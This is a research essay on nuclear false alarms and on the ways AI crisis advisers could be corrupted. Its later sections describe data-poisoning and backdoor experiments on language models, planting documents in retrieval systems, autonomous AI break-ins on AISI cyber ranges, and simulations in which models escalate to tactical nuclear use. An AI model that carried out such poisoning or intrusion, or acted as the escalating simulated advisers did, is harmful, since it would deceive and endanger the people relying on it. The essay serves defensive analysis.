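On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its data somehow passed into the live warning display. This corrects the popular story that someone had put a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not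 know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The data were convincing because they were designed to imitate a real attack. The officers on duty could not immediately tell that the display was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

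Officers found the error by comparing the display with data that had not passed through NORAD's computer. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained this in a memo to President Carter, which Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the display did not match the sensor data. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had registered no launches.

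According to Brown, officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the test data appearing and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Either delay would take up most of the ten minutes or less that a president would have to decide whether to launch.

Accounts of how far the alarm spread also disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, by Space Force writer Smith, says military command centres notified the president, but Brown wrote that officers had seen no need for the conference call that would have included Carter. Brown's memo dates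 from the same month and is probably the better source, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

A similar dispute concerns the date of a phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski, convinced that the United States had to hit back, was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, during a later false alarm. If Gates's account is right, a false warning nearly shaped the advice a president received, even though the officers checking the sensors had begun to doubt it early on.

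*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, describes the connections that made such checks possible. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to four command posts, including SAC and the Pentagon. The other radars, including those that would track missiles from Soviet territory, sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An attacker who controlled NORAD's computer could therefore have hidden those radar tracks from the other command posts, which would still have had the satellite data.

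A faulty chip caused the June 1980 alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. SAC's screens showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later, so bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different figures. NORAD's staff had no display of what their own system was sending.

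NORAD added such a display and spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. When GAO looked again in 1985, false events were still occurring.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. He judged it a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite system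 had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket plumes.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning false. The main one was that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that the new Soviet satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and the older ground radars about 13. If so, Petrov would have had to wait about 17 minutes after the first alarm for the radars to show whether the missile existed. Until then, he could judge the alarm only by his knowledge of American strategy and his low opinion of the satellites. He had good reason to be wary of them, since they had begun to cover all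 the American missile fields only that year.

His argument about the number of missiles makes sense in terms of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred real attacks would begin with five missiles, and that half of all satellite faults would produce about that many false launches. Seeing five launches on the screen would then multiply the odds of a fault versus an attack by 50.

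An attacker that knew Soviet officers dismissed small salvos could begin with five missiles aimed at command posts and send the rest once those had landed. Petrov's rule would also have failed at NORAD in 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one. Comparing separate sensors worked there because it did not depend on what anyone expected an attack to look like.

Petrov, the officer who received the false warning, did not believe it, so it could not change a leader's decision. It is harder to say what would have happened if he had believed it. The Board thought that at most three political leaders could authorise a launch, with about ten minutes to decide. If they had waited for the ground radars, they would have seen no missiles and still had about 13 minutes left. If they had acted on the satellites alone, Petrov's doubt might have been decisive. Much of the story also depends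 on what he told reporters years later. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), for example, relies on a 1999 *Washington Post* report.

### False readings inside an Iranian uranium plant

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the software probably arrived on removable drives or contractors' computers.

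Once inside the plant, Stuxnet reached the small industrial computers that ran the centrifuges. Researchers who analyzed the code found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure. A later version changed the speed of the rotors. The operators' screens showed the plant running normally.

The attackers succeeded at all four steps: they gained access, falsified the readings, misled the operators and kept them running the machines. The operators could see that centrifuges were breaking, but the readings gave them no reason to suspect sabotage, and centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. The deception lasted for months at least and ended after a security company in Belarus investigated a customer's computer that kept restarting. A pressure gauge with its own wiring to the control room might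 have exposed the deception much earlier, since the attackers would have had to falsify its readings separately.

An attacker would find it much harder to do the same to a nuclear warning system. At Natanz the attackers could work slowly, and if one centrifuge survived they could try to break another. They also reportedly prepared on similar centrifuges elsewhere, but nobody can practise on a rival's live command network. False reassurance during a nuclear strike would have to begin at the right minute, work the first time and cover several kinds of sensors.

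*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Stuxnet shows that a state can falsify readings inside a rival's isolated nuclear facility, but no state is yet publicly known to have corrupted a rival's nuclear warning or the advice its leaders receive about nuclear war.

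### How much credit human doubt deserves

Many writers conclude from the false alarms that human doubt has prevented nuclear war. Nathan Orlando, writing in the IISS strategic studies journal *Survival* (2026), explores the crucial role human judgement has played in averting the use of nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, warns that military AI is shortening the time between detection and decision, leaving someone like Petrov less time to hesitate.

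At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the US west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile. Officers should technically have started an emergency call that would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the country's most senior general. They considered it but held back, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom, who was on a lower-level call, told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

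Doubt was most useful when people could check a suspect reading against another source. American officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare NORAD's display with direct data from the sensors, and Petrov could wait for the ground radars. The operators at Natanz had no separate gauge, and a Soviet leader who doubted a RYAN report could only ask for more reports from the same program.

The record also makes human judgement look more reliable than it may be. We can study only the false alarms that ended well, because few historians would have survived a nuclear war to document the one that caused it. A colonel who defied his computer also makes a better story than a routine check, of which there were many. According to Hart and Goldwater, US officers held 3,703 conferences on routine matters between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America.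 They held only four at the next level, which brought in more senior officials, and none at the level that would have included the president.

The safe outcomes of those four serious alarms are weak evidence that the system was safe. If each alarm had had a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 32% of the time. The circumstances were also fairly favourable. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan holds that officials might have been quicker to launch bombers if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if political tensions had been worse. Secrecy could bias the record in either direction, since archives may still hold both worse near-misses and many routine alarms that a computer check resolved.

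The record also doesn't test whether people would recognise a real attack, because there has never been one. Anyone who dismissed every alarm as false would have been right every time. Experiments can vary whether the machine is right, and some researchers have done this by putting people in situations like Petrov's. In real warning centres, people have had practice only at rejecting false alarms, while an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would want them to reject a true one.

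Senators Hart and Goldwater raised this problem after a faulty chip caused false warnings in June 1980. Even after officers had agreed the warnings were false, there seemed to be "an air of confusion" in the command posts. They asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

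## Experiments on poisoning and misleading AI models

Researchers have corrupted many AI models in laboratories, and their results are evidence about the first two steps of a successful attack, gaining access and changing the model's output. The difficulty depends on what the attacker has to reach: the model's training text, the firms that supply the model, the documents it retrieves, or the signals its sensors receive.

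Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. They measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

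### Poison in the public text

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, often 0.1%. That made large models seem fairly safe, because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly two thousand novels.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters, at least for simple backdoors. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce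 gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels, and made up 0.00016% of the training text.

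Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour, making a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training it on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

These pretrained models never went through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

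The backdoor survived post-training. The largest model then issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, but on only 10.5% with the other. Before post-training, the backdoor had barely shown because the model had not yet learned to work as an agent, so a developer who inspected the model at that stage could easily have missed it.

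If the 32 attempts are independent, each could have as little as an 8% chance of success and still produce this figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93%. An 8% chance would be enough for a criminal attacking thousands of users, but not for an attacker who needs a particular assessment to be wrong on a particular night.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the rate after post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, although all three had trained on the same amount of text and the same share of poison. Some attacks on the largest model still worked when the poison made up only one token in 200,000, or 500,000 tokens in total. Hu's backdoor was not reliable at this level, although Souly's was with a similar amount of poison. Leading commercial models are probably far larger than any either team trained, so these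 trends may not continue at that scale.

Poisoning the training text looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset, nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues used. The estimate is an upper limit, and an attacker would also have to get past any filters the developer applies.

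Timing is also a problem for a government that wants to use this method. The text has to be online when a developer collects training data, and the rival's staff have to be using the resulting model when a crisis comes, perhaps years later. The attacker can reduce this uncertainty by poisoning far more text than it needs, but someone may notice.

### Reaching the model through its supplier

Post-training data is harder to reach than web data, but there is much less of it, and outside contractors often help produce it. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors, though they add that researchers have studied this route less.

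They tested what such an infiltrator could achieve with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model further so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Here too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a contractor's client could not protect itself just by buying more data. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

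An attacker could also hide a backdoor in something useful to the victim. Many developers share adapters, small files that specialise an existing model for a task. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in language models, describes research in which people merged malicious adapters with harmless ones, and the merged adapters kept both the useful skill and the backdoor. An intelligence office might download an adapter that expands Russian military abbreviations well and install a backdoor along with it. The adapter would work as advertised, so the office would have no reason to suspect anything.

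### Planting documents for a model to find

In many AI tools, search software picks relevant documents from a collection and passes them to a language model, which bases its answer on them rather than on what it learned in training. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, suits intelligence work because new reports can be added to the collection every hour without retraining the model.

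An attacker can mislead such a tool by adding documents to the collection, without changing the model. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending these collections, credits Zou and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic demonstration. They found that five planted documents per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Five documents would be 0.0005% of a collection of a million.

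The number applies to each question, so the attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask, which is not very hard in a crisis. A government moving its submarines can expect the other side's analysts to ask whether the submarines have left port. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers have since developed attacks that edit documents already in the collection, work on a wider range of questions, or poison images as well as text.

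Access may be easier here than anywhere else, because a state's intelligence collection includes its rival's intercepted messages, captured papers and state newspaper articles. The rival can plant a document by writing it and letting the other side obtain it. Governments used this method on human analysts long before computers, and the analysts learned to ask who wrote a document and why. *TRIS* notes that retrieval systems by default treat the documents they find as reliable.

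The 90% figure still overstates how reliably a rival could mislead an expert, because it measures only whether the model gave the attacker's answer. An analyst who reads that the submarines are in port may also have a satellite photograph of an empty pier. The planted documents would be most useful on questions that no photograph can settle, such as whether the rival would accept a ceasefire.

### Deceiving a sensor

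Fooling a classifier with a physical object is harder than fooling it with an altered image, as in Rautenbach's examples, because the lighting and the camera's distance and angle keep changing.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) designed a pattern of black and white stickers that made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a different road sign. The classifier was wrong in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A person would still have recognised the stop sign. But the team knew exactly how the classifier worked, and it was a small model that only recognised road signs. The experiment is also eight years old, so it doesn't show how well current classifiers would resist this kind of attack.

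Missile trucks are the closest military equivalent to the stop sign. The country that owns them can paint them, cover them or park decoys beside them, and has years to experiment. But it usually would not know the details of the rival's classifier, and could not see whether a pattern had fooled it.

An attacker has far fewer ways to change how a missile in flight appears to sensors. Stickers can't be attached to a rocket plume, so the attacker would have to change how the missile burns or flies while keeping it able to hit the target. There is also no particular reason to expect that a trick that fooled an infrared classifier would work on radar. No comparable public experiment on a missile-warning classifier appears to exist.

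### Breaking into the network

Altering a warning display or a supplier's training files usually requires a break-in, unlike planting text on the web. AISI has tested how well AI models can carry out such a break-in by themselves.

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation,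 "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control equipment.

AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | When AISI reported it | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
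| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier simulations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

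The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI called this "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

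An attacker would face further obstacles on an isolated nuclear command network. The models in AISI's tests started with a connection to the network, which is hard to get when the network has no link to the internet. They also needed that connection throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens per run as it tried something, looked at the result and tried again. An attacker without a live connection would have to write its software in advance, as the makers of Stuxnet did, or get an insider to bring in a computer powerful enough to run the model.

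The goal would be different too. The models in Zero Energy succeeded when they obtained the coded form of an administrator's password, even if their activity was easy to detect. An attacker that wanted to falsify a warning would have to stay hidden and understand unfamiliar, possibly very old equipment.

AISI's results are more relevant to the ordinary networks around nuclear command. Analysts write summaries on office computers, and the companies that supply their software keep training data and models on corporate networks. Haigh thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. An attacker that broke into a supplier could poison a model during post-training, where Souly's experiments suggest that adding clean data would do little to dilute the poison.

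The safeguards that AISI switched off would not stop a government that trained its own model. A government could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In AISI's 2025 tests, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that open models may not match the large improvements that followed.

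### From gibberish to a believable judgement

The backdoors in these experiments produced outputs that researchers could easily score, such as gibberish, German text or a particular command. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would want something much subtler, perhaps a summary that mentions most of the evidence and reads like the work of a careful analyst but describes a real mobilisation as a routine exercise.

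Nobody has published a test of a backdoor like that. To plant one, an attacker would have to write examples of the wrong judgement it wanted without knowing what the crisis would look like. The model would then have to apply those examples to events that happened after it was trained, and its judgement would have to fit whatever else the reader knew. A backdoor that produces gibberish doesn't have to meet these requirements, but any reader would notice the gibberish immediately.

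There is some evidence that backdoors can work in unfamiliar situations. The backdoor still worked when Hu and colleagues tested their agents on topics kept out of the poisoned documents. But the agent always had to produce the same short command, whereas a biased assessment would have to be different every time. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would require more poisoned data.

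The experiment closest to producing a biased judgement is by Wan and colleagues (2023), as described by Souly and colleagues. It used as few as 100 poisoned training examples to make a language model called T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. If a ministry used such a model to score foreign news for hostility, a rival could make every article that mentioned a certain leader look more threatening. That would bias a chart in a briefing, a much smaller effect than getting a model to write a persuasive argument for surrender.

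The experiments make gradual manipulation more plausible than sudden deception, although they tested neither. An attacker trying to bias assessments slightly over several weeks could accept a low success rate, and one mistaken summary among fifty correct ones might go unnoticed. But one trying to give false reassurance while a missile is in flight would have to succeed the first time.

A government can train a missile-warning classifier on its own satellite and radar recordings, so 250 poisoned documents on the web would never reach it. To corrupt that data, a rival would need an insider or the years of misleading force movements that Geist and Lohn described.

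Language models are harder to protect by training them only on secret data. A capable one needs so much text that few governments could train it from secret archives alone, and many military tools start from a commercial or open model already trained on the public web. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on their models. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI, though they ran no poisoning tests.

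Hu's experiment comes closest to testing this arrangement. The poison entered through public text, and the backdoor survived later training, all of it on clean data. A backdoor might therefore survive final training on curated military data, but that training might also remove it, since the military's data and methods would differ from Hu's, and Souly found that some backdoors faded with further clean training.

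If the model is open, the attacker can also download it, check whether the backdoor works, and try again with the next version if it does not. The attacker still could not test the version the rival had adapted on a classified network.

### How well defences work

One defence is for developers to record the provenance, or origin, of every document and exclude sources they do not trust. This is more practical for a collection of intelligence reports than for billions of web pages. The survey of retrieval security lists provenance controls, filters that remove suspicious documents, and methods that limit how much a retrieved document can affect the answer. An intelligence agency cannot exclude its rival's documents, because it wants to study them, but it could at least label them so that the model and its readers can identify the rival's claims.

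Filters that look only at the wording are weak. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a different defence, explains that attackers control the wording and write planted documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in training data, where their most effective poison was ordinary prose with no unusual format for a filter to detect.

Testing the finished model may not help either. Hu's poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. A buyer who ran such tests would conclude that nothing was wrong. Searching for the trigger is slow. If it were one of a million possible phrases, testers who tried ten thousand at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

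Examining a model's internal activity may be a better way to detect backdoors. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did this with models in which researchers had planted backdoors, and could tell when a model was about to misbehave without knowing the trigger. Their method rated a triggered case as more suspicious than a normal one over 99% of the time. They did not know whether it would work on backdoors that had arisen in other ways, and an attacker who knew about the method might design a backdoor to avoid it. A buyer would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet do not usually give.

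A government could put the same question to two models and investigate whenever they disagreed. Suppose each model had a 5% chance of carrying a rival's backdoor. If those chances were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%. If both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages, it could be close to 5%, and the second model would add almost no protection.

The poisoning experiments suggest that a single set of poisoned pages might affect models from several companies. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly's experiment worked on models of very different sizes, and the attacker in Hu's experiment did not need to know a model's design or how its developer would train it. Two language models that agree about a rival's intentions may therefore be far less independent than an infrared satellite and a radar that agree about a missile.

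## Simulations of AI models as nuclear crisis advisers

A rival that knew how a sound model tends to respond in a crisis could shape the crisis accordingly, for instance by issuing or avoiding an ultimatum, and might not need to poison the model or break into a network. Researchers have put many models into simulated crises, some of them nuclear. None of their studies tested an adversary trying to corrupt an adviser, so the results can only show how predictable the models are and what changes their advice.

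### Twenty-one crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

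Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of the games (20 of 21). Payne gives the same figure for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of the games, which is right only if tactical strikes are included.

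No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which models controlled eight nations during a 14-day crisis, and none of the models de-escalated. A rival trying to frighten a model into recommending surrender would have had little success in these games.

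### What changed when there was a deadline

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, and the scenario set a deadline in the other 12. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents came to predict that it would hold back, and they escalated against it safely. When it played itself in a crisis over an alliance, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signals. Of all the studies' results, these come closest to showing how a rival could exploit a model it had not tampered with. The rival would make small demands, set no deadline, and keep the situation from looking like a last chance.

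The same games show how badly this could go wrong. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing just before GPT-5.2 struck. The models had usually forecast each other well, and Claude's forecasts were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale where all-out war scores 1,000. A government that had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could make the same mistake with a real opponent.

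The deadlines may not have caused the change. Payne wrote them into particular scenarios, which included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, and such high stakes could make a model more aggressive even without a time limit. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, but thinks deadlines are the better explanation because each model behaved in a recognisable way across different scenarios. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

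### Eight models and 151 scenarios

Payne ran a few long games, whereas *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models many short questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI. Its experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They put each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

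The escalation scenarios offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There were no correct answers, so the scores describe tendencies. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Almost all of the nuclear choices across the models were threats. No model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

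Models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

| Model | All five answers matched | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
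| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The wording had a fairly small effect on the answers. One version added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The order of the options made little difference to the escalation answers, although Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time in the arms control questions. Jensen and colleagues did not test the order of the facts within a scenario.

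The country the model was advising made a much larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. A rival can't change which country the model advises, but it can use the country to predict the advice. Some of the difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear policies. In a sample of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

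### What the older wargames found

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison with human experts. In the study, 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams, played advisers to a US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, but the more advanced GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine.

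Some of the differences look like weaknesses in an adviser. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with little real argument, and describing the team members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing said the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

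Human teams and all three models changed their advice according to whether China called for calm or became more aggressive. A rival can therefore influence both human and AI advisers just by choosing what to say in public. AI would pose a particular danger if a model responded more strongly or more predictably than an experienced official would.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a version of the same crisis but let five models answer in their own words (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*). They scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08, and they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed by more than a change of wording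 could explain.

The researchers also switched off the random element in how a model picks its words and rephrased the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rephrasing could change the answers more than the randomness had. An intelligence office could therefore set its model to give the same answer every time and still get different advice when another analyst worded the question differently.

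Newer models still have this problem, but the studies measured it too differently to show whether it has shrunk. Some models are now fairly consistent on multiple-choice questions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 72% agreement. The newer models also adapt their advice to the state they are advising, whereas the 2024 models ignored the personalities they were given. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network.

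### Giving a model conflicting reports

An adversary usually can't write the prompts a rival's staff give their AI model, but it can supply some of the reports the model reads. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on battles since 1945, with some of the facts replaced by conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Three AI models scored the resulting plans using checklists written by experts.

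Replacing 40% of the facts with false ones lowered the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.84 to 0.48, while deleting 40% of the text lowered it only to 0.74. According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction, rather than weigh the sources or become more cautious.

These were battlefield decisions, and nobody designed the false reports to produce a particular mistake. The experiment shows that conflicting reports make a model's plans worse. Making the model recommend what an attacker wants is harder, because if it picks arbitrarily between a report that submarines have sailed and one that they are in port, it will choose the attacker's preferred version only some of the time. Forty per cent is also a lot of false information to get past a competent intelligence service.

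### Rehearsing against a copy

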